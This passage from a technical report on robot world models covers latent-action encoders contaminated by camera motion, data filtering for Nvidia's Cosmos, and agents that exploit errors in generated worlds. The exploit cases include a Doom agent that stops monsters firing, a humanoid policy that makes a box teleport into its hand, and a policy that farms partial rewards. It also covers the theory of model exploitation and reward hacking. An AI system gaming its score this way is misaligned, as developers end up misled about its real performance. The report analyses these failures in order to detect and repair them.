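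### DreamDojo's 44,000 hours

The largest test of the method so far uses footage from a constantly moving camera. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) used 44,711 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands to train the robot world model that appeared in the tests of failed actions. Paid contributors supplied 43,827 of those hours. Another 829 came from EgoDex, a public collection recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset, and the last 55 came from the team's laboratory. The collection therefore has fewer cuts and replays than web video, but the view shifts whenever the wearer looks around.

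DreamDojo's latent action is a list of 32 numbers that can each take any value. An encoder and decoder with 700 million parameters learned it from the human videos and some robot recordings. The team then further trained Cosmos-Predict2.5, an existing video model from Nvidia, on the human videos, using the latent actions in place of real ones. Finally, they replaced the layer that receives the actions and trained the whole model on robot recordings with real commands. This last stage doesn't use the latent actions, but it starts from what the rest of the network learned from them.

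The codes clearly contain useful information. For the EgoDex videos, the headset had recorded the real hand positions, so the researchers could compare latent actions with true ones. They trained a model in four ways, gave each version the same robot training, and scored its videos against real ones in decibels, where higher is better:

- 19.95 without any human video;
- 19.92 with human video but no actions;
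- 20.34 with human video and latent actions;
- 20.47 with human video and the recorded hand positions.

The latent actions gave about three quarters of the benefit of real labels, although the whole range is small. Half a decibel is roughly an 11 percent reduction in squared pixel error.

Gao and colleagues also looked for frame pairs with similar codes and found pairs from different collections in which people and robots were making the same movement. They conclude that the code captures human actions in particular. These pairs show that the code contains the action, but they can't rule out that it contains other things too.

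### Testing the codes for camera movement

Wei and colleagues tested DreamDojo's encoder on pairs of frames in which nobody had moved. The second frame was either a copy of the first or the first shifted by 3 pixels, as if someone had nudged the camera. The table shows the median code size as a fraction of the size of a typical code for real movement. "Corrected" refers to the encoder after a repair described below.

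| Second frame | DreamDojo's encoder | Corrected encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.527 | 0.043 |
| Shifted sideways by 3 pixels | 0.536 | 0.096 |
| Shifted up or down by 3 pixels | 0.529 | 0.064 |

Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that camera movement enters the code. However, the exact copy produced a code almost as large as the shifted frames did. The encoder may have given every pair roughly the same offset, with the shift adding very little. Subtracting the code for the copy from the code for the shifted frame would show what the shift added, but the published figures give only the size of each code, which isn't enough to do this.

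The evidence that the background enters the code is stronger. On a scale where identical codes score 1 and unrelated ones score 0, the codes for two different actions from the same recording had an average similarity of 0.283, compared with 0.132 for the same action in different recordings. So the codes depended more on the setting than on the action.

The correction, called CD-LAM, trains the encoder further with three changes:

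- Errors on the hands, robot and handled objects count 50 times as much as errors on the background.
- Codes for the same kind of action, such as pouring or cutting, move closer together, and codes for different kinds move apart. This uses 12 broad verb labels taken from the datasets' descriptions, which covered 37 percent of the frame pairs.
- A pair of identical frames has to produce a code near zero.

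The team then trained the world model on the corrected codes, and finally on about 300 hours of robot recordings with commands. To test how well the model followed actions, they tracked points on the robot and the objects and measured, in pixels, how much the movement of those points differed from the reference video. Each cell below gives the error for the released DreamDojo model, then for the corrected one.

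| Commands given to the model | 2B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded commands | 12.63 → 8.24 | 11.11 → 7.73 |
| No movement | 10.71 → 5.03 | 9.36 → 2.18 |
| Commands from a different video | 24.36 → 22.55 | 24.82 → 21.11 |

In the second row, the picture should stay still, but the released model's output kept moving. The model had already been trained for 50,000 updates on robot recordings with logged commands, so this labeled data had not removed the fault.

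CD-LAM also translates robot commands into codes in a new way, which may account for part of the improvement. The comparison is fairer before robot training, when both versions had learned from the same videos for the same number of updates. At that stage, the correction reduced the error from 34.00 to 19.63 pixels for the 2B model and from 40.29 to 29.87 pixels for the 14B model.

It is less certain that camera movement caused the bad control. When Wei and colleagues left out the third change and a related limit on the size of the codes, the response to shifted frames rose from about 0.1 to 0.64, as expected if the code were recording camera movement again. But the movement error fell slightly, from 17.23 to 16.10 pixels. Leaving out the emphasis on hands and objects raised it to 18.40, and leaving out the verb labels raised it to 19.07. In this experiment, making the code describe the action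 mattered more than making it ignore small shifts.

When a model keeps moving after a command to stay still, the cause may also be that the robots in its training demonstrations rarely stayed still. The models trained on expert behavior, discussed in the previous section, have a similar problem.

### Effects on policies

Wei and colleagues also tested whether better codes produce better robot policies. They trained two policies to predict latent actions for about 700,000 clips of human video, one with DreamDojo's codes and the other with the corrected codes. They then trained both on the same robot demonstrations. The corrected codes raised the success rate from 95.7 to 96.3 percent in LIBERO, the simulated tasks used earlier to test failed actions. In LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, objects, camera position and other conditions, the success rate rose from 75.7 to 78.3 percent, averaged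 over three training runs.

The gain was 6.3 points with new object layouts, 5.2 with new background textures, and only 0.7 with new camera positions. If camera movement in the code had been the main problem, one might expect the camera tests to show the largest gain, but the policies already succeeded in over 92 percent of them, which left little room for improvement.

Another experiment used 12 tasks on which an existing policy had mostly struggled in unfamiliar scenes. Success in randomized scenes rose from 28.8 to 33.8 percent, a gain of 5 points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.8 to 8.2). Each policy was trained once, so the interval covers only the variation between test episodes.

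None of these policies were trained in a generated world. The studies connect footage to codes, and codes to the behavior of a world model or a policy. Nobody has yet traced a pattern of camera movement from footage through a generated world to an agent trained in it.

### How much labeled data is enough?

There is good evidence that a small amount of labeled data can tie the codes to real actions when the labels come from the same world as the unlabeled video. Nikulin and colleagues needed labels for only 2.5 percent of their recordings to reach 44 percent of the fully labeled result, and Dreamer 4 also needed action logs for only a small part of its footage.

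Web video is different because the labels would have to come from a robot, while the unlabeled footage shows people. Nikulin and colleagues tested a similar case by learning codes from three of their simulated bodies and using labels from the fourth. Labels again improved the codes, but the final policy was no better than one trained only on the labeled recordings. They call this "slightly concerning" and suggest that tracked hand positions might replace action labels in first-person video.

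Weaker labels may be enough to correct an existing encoder. CD-LAM's verb labels contain no motor commands, and one hour of video gave about 80 percent of the improvement that 1,000 hours did. The final stage still used robot recordings in addition to this video.

The variety of the labeled actions matters as well as the amount. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, define a model's controllability as how much better it predicts the next state when it knows the action than when it doesn't. They prove that

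controllability ≤ I(action; next state | current state).

The right side is the mutual information between the action and what follows, which is how much you can learn about one from the other once you know the current state. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, this is zero, and a larger model can't raise it.

Bateman and colleagues therefore had a simulated robot seek out actions whose effects its recordings didn't yet show. Adding 500 such episodes to 3,000 expert demonstrations made the world model respond to arm commands as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes. For the cooking channel, the same approach would mean collecting labeled clips in which the hand reaches while the camera stays still, and others in which the camera pans while the hand rests. A few of these would help more than many more clips in which both move together.

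### Changing the action while the scene stays fixed

Developers can look for this fault before any agent trains in the world, by keeping the starting picture the same and changing only the action. Wei and colleagues' tests suggest a procedure:

1. Give the encoder the same frame twice, then a slightly shifted copy, and compare the two codes with each other.
2. Start a rollout with the command for no movement. The robot should stay where it is.
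3. Take the actions from another video and apply them to this scene. The robot should make the other video's movement, without bringing along its camera movement or background.
4. Repeat this from many starting pictures, because a code may mean one thing in a kitchen and another in a warehouse.

Wei and colleagues' error measure follows points on the robot and the objects by their position in the picture, so a panning view and a drifting arm can produce the same error. Evaluations should therefore track the background separately from the robot. If the camera is supposed to be fixed, points on the wall should stay still whatever the command.

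Measuring picture quality can't replace these tests. A standard measure of image agreement explained only 14 percent of the variation in movement error across Wei and colleagues' rollouts.

Developers could also check the footage by estimating the camera's movement from the background and comparing it with the movement of the hands. If the two are strongly correlated, the codes are likely to mix them. But this check depends on locating the hands, and Gao and colleagues report that programs for doing so often struggle when the camera moves or something covers the hand.

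Only the first step in the list requires access to the encoder. An outside tester could try the other three on any generated world that can start from a chosen picture and accepts the same commands.

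## Agents that exploit errors in the generated world

In most of the tests described so far, someone chose the actions in advance. An agent in training chooses its own actions and keeps those that raise its score. This can lead to model exploitation, where the policy does well in the generated world because of errors in that world, then does badly in reality.

### The Doom agent that stopped monsters from firing

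The best-known case comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. They used a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across the room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The level counts as solved if the average score over 100 attempts is above 750.

First, 10,000 rounds played by an agent making random moves were recorded. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. The policy had only 1,088 adjustable parameters. At this stage it played only the learned game, not the real one, and an evolutionary algorithm improved it by favoring the variants that survived longest.

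In early experiments, the agent discovered a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish, and neither effect is possible in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the agent could exploit errors in the generated world. First, the model only approximated the game, and didn't even keep track of how many monsters were in the room. Second, the agent received the model's internal memory as an input. A person playing Doom sees only the screen, but this agent had access to something like the game program's memory, so it could learn which movements changed that memory to its advantage.

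### Adding randomness to the learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber made the trick harder by making the learned game less predictable. Their predictor gives several possible continuations, each with a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks among them. At a low temperature, the program nearly always picks the most likely continuation, but raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely ones more often, so the fireballs follow more erratic paths.

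They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each agent in 100 rounds of the real game.

| Temperature in training | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves, no training | – | 210 |
| Best entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 |

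The agents with the highest scores in the learned game were the worst in the real one, where they did no better than random moves. But the fault in the 0.10 row is simpler than the vanishing fireballs. At that temperature, the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, because the program never picks a continuation in which a fireball forms, so the agent has nothing to dodge and learns nothing. A developer could catch this before training by running the learned game with random moves and counting the fireballs. This check would probably miss a trick that depends on a particular sequence of movements, since random moves would rarely produce it.

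At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the learned one, because the learned game was now harder. The added randomness also meant that the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. At 1.30, the learned game became too hard to learn from, and the real score fell again. Scores in the learned game fell as the temperature rose, so they could not be used to identify 1.15 as the best setting. Finding it required testing in the real environment, which is easy for Doom but much harder for a robot.

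Agents also exploit hand-written simulators. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, describes hide-and-seek agents in a conventional physics engine. The seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, because the engine let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the corner of the room by hitting the wall at the right angle. In another case, agents in the strategy game StarCraft II left the area where they controlled their units, so the game's built-in player took over and fought for them. The developers fixed this by changing the rule at the boundary. A learned world has no such rule to edit, so correcting an error requires new data or further training.

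### A box that jumped into a robot's hand

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem with a real robot in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*. The task was for Unitree's G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it above a table.

The world model, which had 1.4 billion parameters and the same design as Dreamer 4, learned from 16.5 hours of "play", in which the real robot made varied movements without a fixed task. Another part of the network scored each generated frame by whether it looked like part of a demonstration of the task, based on labels from a person. The policy then practiced in 64-step episodes lasting 6.4 seconds each. Unlike Dreamer 4's policy, it learned from scratch, and nothing kept it close to recorded behavior.

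The policy found errors in the generated world that earned it a high score. In one published rollout, the robot moves its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleports into its grasp. In another, the box moves toward the hand while the hand stays well away from it. The scoring network scored single frames, so a frame with the box in the hand looked like a successful lift no matter how the box got there.

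Amigo and colleagues don't explain why the model made these errors. Perhaps the recordings rarely showed a hand in the lifting pose without a box in it, so the model filled in the box. That would resemble the case of the blue ball that turned into a square.

The G1's world model was trained on robot play. Only the network that compresses the frames had first been trained on other data, which was another collection of robot recordings. The study therefore shows how errors in a generated world affect an agent's behavior, but not whether regularities inherited from web video do the same. Amigo and colleagues plan to build on video models pretrained on internet footage in future work, which would let them test this.

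### Seven rounds of repair

The researchers searched for errors in two ways. First, a person wearing a headset and motion sensors controlled the robot inside the generated world with their own movements and looked for places where the model went wrong. The team then recorded more real data of those situations. Controlling the robot this way is practical because the model takes high-level commands, such as arm positions, which a person can reproduce.

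Second, the researchers used reinforcement learning to find the errors. When a policy had learned to exploit the model, they ran that policy on the real robot and recorded the result. In the generated world, the lifting pose brought the box into the hand, but on the real robot the box stayed where it was. The recording therefore gave the model the true outcome of the movement it had predicted wrongly.

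They repeated this seven times, adding 0.19 to 1 hour of recordings per round and 4.4 hours in total. After each round, they went back to the model trained on the original play data and trained it further on everything collected so far. In the published comparisons, the box stays in place in the repaired model.

Amigo and colleagues then tested the finished policy on the real robot, along with policies for two simpler tasks. In one, Unitree's four-legged Go2 pushes a cube into a soccer goal, and in the other, a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block into position. The table shows the number of successes in ten attempts. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy using only the scores of its attempts. The team's method also uses a small second model to calculate how each action affected the score. In the last column, this small model generated the rollouts as well.

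| Task | Team's method | PPO in the same world | Imitating demonstrations | Small model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 lifts a box | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Go2 pushes a cube | 9 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Arm pushes a block | 9 | 1 | not tested | 0 |

The imitation score for the cube counts attempts that only brought it close to the goal.

These results show that a policy trained entirely in a repaired world can work on a real robot. They don't show how much the repair contributed, because the researchers report no success rate for a policy trained in the unrepaired world. On the G1, the policy beat imitation by a single attempt. PPO succeeded only once in the same repaired world, so removing the known exploits doesn't guarantee a good policy, although PPO may have failed for other reasons. The zeros in the last column suggest that the world's quality matters a great deal. In the small model's version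 of the Go2 task, the cube kept appearing out of nowhere.

It is also unclear whether the targeted data were better than ordinary data. Wang and colleagues propose judging such loops by how much ability they add per hour of real interaction, compared with collecting data uniformly. For the G1, this comparison would require recording another 4.4 hours of ordinary play and training a second model on it. Bateman and colleagues doubt that adding failures is enough, because the model has to be accurate for every policy that training produces, from the weakest to the strongest. The seven rounds partly address this, since the data in each round came from a policy that had exploited the current model.

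Running a policy that is known to be wrong is acceptable when the worst result is a robot failing to pick up a box. The G1's arm targets also couldn't change by more than 0.02 radians per step, or about 11 degrees per second. If a self-driving car's policy had learned that other vehicles vanish when it drives at them, its developer couldn't test that exploit this way.

### Two grasps in the wrong order

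An invented example shows how a generated world can lead training toward worse behavior. A robot can grasp carefully or carelessly. It earns 1 point for a success and loses 0.1 points for grasping carefully, because that takes longer.

| | Real success rate | Success rate in the model | Cost | Real value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 85% | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Careless | 10% | 80% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

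The model overestimates the value of the careful grasp by 0.15 and that of the careless one by 0.70. The 0.55 difference between these errors exceeds the careful grasp's real advantage of 0.50, so the model ranks the careless grasp higher. The model still gives the careful grasp the higher success rate, so a developer who compared only success rates would see the right order. If the penalty for being careful were 0.04 instead of 0.1, the model would also rank the values correctly, with 0.81 for the careful grasp and 0.80 for the careless one.

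Now suppose the robot uses the careless grasp with probability *p* and the careful one otherwise:

real value = 0.60 − 0.50*p*

value in the model = 0.75 + 0.05*p*

Training in the model increases *p* to 1. The developer sees the score rise from 0.75 to 0.80 while the real value falls from 0.60 to 0.10.

### Why large sets of policies contain reversals

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from May 2026, uses this kind of reversal to define model exploitation. It writes *J*(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect, with later rewards counting for less. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

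J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

A model that overstates every policy's value by the same amount is safe by this definition, because the order of the policies stays the same. The definition describes a property of the model and doesn't require that any agent find the two policies. The Doom and G1 studies instead describe what happened when agents were trained in a model.

The main theorem applies to sets that contain at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. If some policies in the set are better than others both in the model and in reality, and the two rankings differ, then the set contains a reversed pair, meaning two policies that the model ranks in the opposite order from reality.

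The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose one change raises the value in the model and lowers it in reality, as a slightly higher *p* does in the grasping example. Then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies whose order in the model is the reverse of their order in reality. If no such change exists anywhere, every small improvement in the model is also an improvement in reality, and the paper shows that the two rankings must then be identical. This last step works because *J* is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behavior in a small region determines its behavior everywhere.

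The theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best one, however small the distance, so reversals are not limited to bad policies that training would never produce.

However, the theorem assumes that the rankings differ. The proof adds only that they can't differ just by ties, where one ranking treats two policies as equal and the other doesn't. A model can therefore be inaccurate without being exploitable. In one of the paper's examples, mixing 30 percent pure randomness into the true transition probabilities didn't change the order of a simple family of policies. But the assumption that the rankings differ is realistic, because a learned model of a kitchen is very unlikely to rank every possible policy correctly.

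The requirement of a large set is harder to satisfy. The paper assumes a finite number of situations, and a set of policies is large enough only if behavior can vary independently in each situation. A neural network can't vary its behavior independently for every possible camera image, because it has far fewer parameters than there are images. Strictly speaking, then, the theorem doesn't cover the policies that robots use. But the argument about small changes still works for any policy that training can adjust gradually. The ranking is wrong even in the grasping example, which has only one parameter.

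### Wrong physics and wrong rewards

In reward hacking, the flaw is in the score. In the Go2 experiment, for example, the scoring network gave 1 point for some useful frames and 10 for frames with the cube in the goal. With episodes of 64 steps, PPO learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting 1 point at a time. The same behavior could earn as many points in a real room, so more accurate physics wouldn't fix it. The teleporting box is the opposite case, because the developers wanted the box in the robot's hand but the model was wrong about how it would get there.

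In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking as a reversed ranking too, with two reward functions in place of two worlds. Their proofs don't carry over to world models because

value = sum of (reward for each situation and action × expected number of visits, counting later visits less).

The value is proportional to the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles it. But changing the transition probabilities changes where the agent goes next, which affects every later step. Probabilities also can't be negative and must add up to 1, restrictions that don't apply to rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore needed a new proof, which covers both problems.

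The paper also shows that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking with a suitably chosen wrong reward. The reverse isn't true. If the score depends only on which button an agent presses, a wrong reward can reverse the ranking of two policies, but wrong physics can't, because nothing after the press affects the score.

Developers often compare just a few finished policies, and the theorem about large sets doesn't apply to them. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set of policies nearly always allows an imperfect reward function without reversals. The new paper reports that world models have no such guarantee and presents this as bad news, but its counterexample contains no reversals. It has three policies: one earns the full reward in every situation, one never earns anything, and one falls in between. Every possible world model ranks them correctly, so no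 imperfect ranking exists. For finite sets in general, the question is still open.

### How far ahead a model can be trusted

Tiny reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a relaxed version. A model is ε-exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies that differ by more than ε both in reality and in the model.

This allows a positive result. Let δ be the model's largest error, meaning the greatest difference, over all situations and actions, between the real and the predicted probability of any outcome. Let γ, a number below 1, be the factor by which each step's reward counts less than the one before. The effective horizon is 1 / (1 − γ), so a γ of 0.99 corresponds to planning about 100 steps ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a model has no reversal larger than ε as long as the effective horizon is no longer than the safe horizon:

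H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For an ε of 1, which is the most an agent can earn in one step, the formula gives these values:

| Largest error δ | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

Planning three times as far ahead requires a model about ten times as accurate. The G1's training used a discount factor γ of 0.99, so for this guarantee to hold, the model's error would have to be at most about 1 in 10,000 in every situation.

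No current video model is likely to meet that standard, because δ measures the worst error anywhere. If a single movement always makes the box teleport, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps. δ would be close to 1 even for a good model if it were measured on images, since even a slight blur would make almost every generated frame differ from every real one. The formula makes more sense for coarse descriptions, such as "the box is in the hand".

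The formula gives a worst case, and real reversals can be much smaller. In two of the paper's three-state examples, both with an effective horizon of ten steps, the models had errors of 0.81 and 0.64. The formula allowed reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52, but the largest actual ones were 0.66 and 4.35, so the less accurate model had the smaller reversal.

The relaxed definition can also make a serious problem look minor. In the grasping example, the two grasps are 0.50 apart in reality but only 0.05 apart in the model. The definition counts a reversal only if both differences exceed ε, so a developer who set ε to 0.1 would ignore this one, even though it eliminates most of the robot's successes. Training can still favor the worse grasp, because even a small advantage in the model is enough to steer it. The safe horizon doesn't have this weakness. Its proof limits the error in each policy's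 value to ε, so the policy chosen in the model can be at most 2ε worse than the best one.

### What "unavoidable" means in practice

The paper's claim that exploitation is "essentially unavoidable" for large sets of policies concerns only whether a reversed pair exists. Training may not find the pair, the difference may be small, and the final policy may still succeed. Ha and Schmidhuber's learned game couldn't keep track of the monsters, so it must have scored some policies wrongly, but the agent trained at temperature 1.15 still beat the best score on the public leaderboard.

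A repair can also work without making the model accurate. Suppose the developers in the grasping example record some real careless grasps, and the model's estimate for them falls from 80 to 40 percent. The estimate is still four times too high, but the model now correctly ranks careful grasps, at 75 percent, above careless ones.

The theorem rules out a certificate that holds for every policy. A world that has passed a test for all known exploits probably contains others, and the next policy may find one. Even a model that is 99 percent accurate on average can fail on one crucial step that a policy learns to repeat, as Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*.

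They propose training the model against the policy that it misjudges most:

choose the model that minimizes the largest |real value − value in the model| over all policies.

They prove that finding this worst policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the agent is rewarded for the model's error at each step instead of for doing a task. In simple control tasks, their method reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. This work strengthens the case for the idea behind the G1's repair, although the G1's policies were trained to get a high task score and encountered the errors in the process.

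Other developers accept that the model makes errors and limit their effect. *WoVR* (2026) restricts how reinforcement learning uses the imagined rollouts, and *HaWMPO* (2026) gives less weight to action sequences that a detector marks as hallucinated. Both depend on detecting errors during training, which a later section covers.

### Repairing a model with judgments of realism

Collecting data with a real robot is slow and sometimes dangerous. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) suggest using human judgment instead. Even a person who doesn't know how to drive around a skidding truck can see at once that the truck shouldn't pass through a wall.

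In one method, a person compares two generated steps and picks the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism. In the example given for this method, one agent reaches the goal of a maze in seven steps by walking around the walls, while another reaches it in three by cutting through a wall. A person asked which agent did better might choose the second, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

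The model assigns each step a probability, and the method turns the two probabilities into a prediction of the person's choice:

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(log p(A) − log p(B))).

Training adjusts the model so that these predictions match the actual choices, which makes realistic steps more likely and unrealistic ones less likely.

A single comparison between two steps provides little information. Models trained from scratch on comparisons needed about a million of them to do as well as models trained on 1,000 recorded steps, though in one puzzle the comparison-trained models ended up far more accurate. RENEW therefore starts from a trained model and asks mainly about situations where that model is uncertain. It finds these situations by training three copies of the model and checking where they disagree.

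The researchers tested this in mazes, starting with models trained on 500 recorded steps. The table shows the percentage of steps predicted correctly.

| Maze size | Before repair | 1,600 comparisons, chosen at random | 1,600 comparisons, chosen by RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

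In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, randomly chosen comparisons made the model worse, while RENEW's choices improved it. But in two simple control tasks with continuous motion, random comparisons did better than RENEW's when each question offered two options. RENEW's advantage therefore depends on whether the copies disagree where the model is wrong.

A program with access to the correct answers, not a person, made every comparison in these experiments, so fatigue and confusion didn't affect the results. The researchers also didn't train a policy in the repaired models, so they measured errors that a policy could exploit but didn't test whether one would. An agent needs only one gap in a wall to take a shortcut, and a 5 percent error rate could leave dozens of wrong steps in a 20-by-20 maze, which has up to 1,600 combinations of position and move.

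### Which errors people can see

Bhamidipaty and colleagues limit their claim to coarse violations, such as objects that pass through walls or disappear, and don't expect people to judge fine details of how liquids flow. The G1's teleporting box and the box that moves without being touched are both coarse violations.

Many of the errors described in this report would be harder to catch this way. A Doom monster that never fires is an error, but it only shows over a long stretch of play, because monsters in the real game also pause. RENEW's experiments compared single steps. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that slower or longer processes may need longer clips, but these are harder to compare because small errors build up and obscure the difference.

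False successes are even harder to detect. In the grasping example, every careless success in the model could look completely realistic, and the only error would be that careless grasps succeed in eight of ten attempts instead of one. People who can recognize an impossible event still can't tell from a single clip that a possible event happens too often.

People may also notice an error only when they can compare it with a better version. In the study of playback speed, viewers preferred corrected videos to the slow originals, but they saw both versions. If two generated steps share an error, such as a cup that falls too slowly, choosing the more realistic step doesn't correct it.

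Applying the method to video would also raise a technical problem, because the formula needs the probability that the model assigns to each step. The maze models calculate this probability directly, but a model like Dreamer 4 learns to remove noise from frames and doesn't provide it in a simple form.

### Looking for exploits before the real training

An ordinary audit can't include the policy that will later exploit the model. The G1 study suggests getting around this by training a policy only to find errors and then discarding it. The developer can watch its highest-scoring rollouts first, since exploits raise the score. Teleporting boxes should be obvious there, even if they are too rare to show up in a random sample of rollouts. Using more than one training algorithm makes sense because the team's method and PPO learned very different behavior in the same world.

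Exploits that look realistic have to be tested outside the generated world, but the test can be short. If the model predicts that a careless grasp works 80 percent of the time, ten real attempts are enough to check. A grasp with that success rate would have less than one chance in a thousand of succeeding three times or fewer, while one that works 10 percent of the time would almost always succeed three times or fewer. Detecting that the careful grasp works 70 percent of the time rather than the predicted 85 would take many more attempts. The developer can test the careless grasp first, because large exaggerations are the easiest to detect and the most likely to make a bad policy rank first.

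## How Nvidia filtered the video for Cosmos

Nvidia has described the footage used to train Cosmos, its family of video world models, in three papers. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) covers the first version, *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) covers Cosmos-Predict2.5, and *Cosmos 3* (2026) covers the generation released in May 2026. Other world models build on Cosmos, including DreamDojo, which started from Cosmos-Predict2.5. Regularities in Cosmos's footage can therefore carry over to the generated worlds where robots train.

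| Version | Collected | Kept for pre-training | Content categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Cosmos | 20 million hours | about 100 million clips | 9 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 35 million hours | about 200 million clips | 26 |
| Cosmos 3 | 3 billion videos | 347.7 million clips | 47 |

For the first version of Cosmos, Nvidia took the video for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from its own collections and the public internet. It reported the mix by subject: 20 percent nature, 16 percent hands and object handling, 16 percent navigation, 11 percent driving, 10 percent human activity, 8 percent first-person video, 8 percent moving cameras, 4 percent computer-rendered scenes and 7 percent other material. During filtering, Nvidia increased the share of human activity and reduced that of landscapes. It isn't clear whether the published shares describe the footage before or after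 that change.

Cosmos 3's second training stage, mid-training, uses 74.7 million clips. Nvidia took 46.0 percent of this mix from the pre-training clips, using stricter filters. Another 43.9 percent shows robots, driving and people at work, and the last 10.1 percent covers difficult cases such as very fast motion.

Nvidia explains what its filters remove but doesn't measure what patterns they add. The side effects suggested here are therefore inferences from how each filter works, except where a study measured them.

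### How far a filter can shift the mix

Filters can change the mix of clips by passing some kinds more often than others. Suppose slow motion makes up 5 percent of the raw clips. If the filters pass 8 percent of slow-motion clips but only 4 percent of all clips, slow motion will make up 10 percent of what remains.

Stricter filters allow larger shifts of this kind. Nvidia reports that about 30 percent of clips survived filtering for the first Cosmos, but only about 4 percent did for Cosmos-Predict2.5. If every clip of one type passed, that type's share of the data would grow about 3.3 times for the first Cosmos and 25 times for Cosmos-Predict2.5. These are upper limits, and the real shifts are probably much smaller, but a stricter filter doesn't necessarily produce a more faithful sample of the world.

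### Splitting at cuts

All three versions start by splitting videos at the cuts between shots. Otherwise, the model could learn that one place sometimes turns into another. Nvidia used a program called TransNetV2, which found between 77 and 95 percent of the cuts in four test collections, so some clips probably still contain a cut.

Splitting also separates related events. A cooking video may show a hand putting a pan in the oven and then cut to the finished dish. After the split, neither clip shows both the action and its result.

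The minimum clip length could favor slow motion. The first Cosmos discarded clips under 2 seconds, and Cosmos-Predict2.5 raised the minimum to 5 seconds. For example, if a broadcast shows a goal in a 3-second shot and then a 12-second replay at quarter speed, the newer rule discards the live shot and keeps the replay.

### Static clips, shaky cameras and slow robots

For the first Cosmos, Nvidia used a classifier of pixel motion to remove clips that were static or had sudden, random camera movement, usually from hand-held cameras. This should reduce the camera shake that can get into latent actions. But bystanders often film accidents by hand, so the filter may also remove crashes and falls, leaving a larger share of planned events filmed from a tripod.

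Removing static clips leaves few examples in which nothing happens. This might be part of why DreamDojo tends to keep moving after a command to stay still, since the video for Cosmos-Predict2.5 also went through a motion filter, and Nvidia removed nearly static videos from its robot recordings. Nobody has tested this explanation against the others. For Cosmos 3, Nvidia kept the idle periods in recordings with logged actions and noted their length, so developers can choose how much stillness to include. It still rejected static videos from the general footage.

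When preparing Cosmos-Predict2.5, Nvidia also sped up robot videos that it considered too slow. This makes the robots' pace more consistent, but it also speeds up everything else in the picture. At double speed, a cup that falls off the table accelerates at about 39 meters per second squared, four times the normal rate. The model could learn weak gravity from slow-motion web clips and strong gravity from sped-up robot clips, which would be hard to correct with one adjustment.

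### Blurred pictures and overlaid text

Nvidia then applied two quality filters. One used a model trained on human scores to rate clips for noise, blur, bad exposure and similar distortions, and removed the worst 15 percent. The other removed clips with a low aesthetic score, but Nvidia set the threshold cautiously because beauty matters less for robots.

Fast objects blur in ordinary footage but not in high-speed footage, so a blur filter is likely to remove more fast motion than slow motion. Together with the minimum clip length, this could help explain the slow falls described earlier.

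Nvidia relaxed this step for Cosmos 3. It gave each clip three quality scores and checked for about 100 specific defects. It rejected clips with split screens, rotated pictures or static scenes, but kept those with motion blur or overlaid text in the pre-training data and labeled them. In mid-training, Nvidia again favored attractive footage by applying a stricter aesthetic cutoff. It also included extra clips of fast motion at that stage, which suggests that such motion was still too rare or too difficult for the model. Nvidia doesn't say whether filtering had made it rare.

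The first two versions removed clips with too much text added in editing. Nvidia noticed that such text often appears alongside visual effects, and a model trained on it might put captions in a generated room. However, dashcams and security cameras often print the time on the picture, so this filter could remove footage of real collisions. It could also remove replays labeled "slow motion" on screen and leave the unlabeled ones, whose speed is harder to identify.

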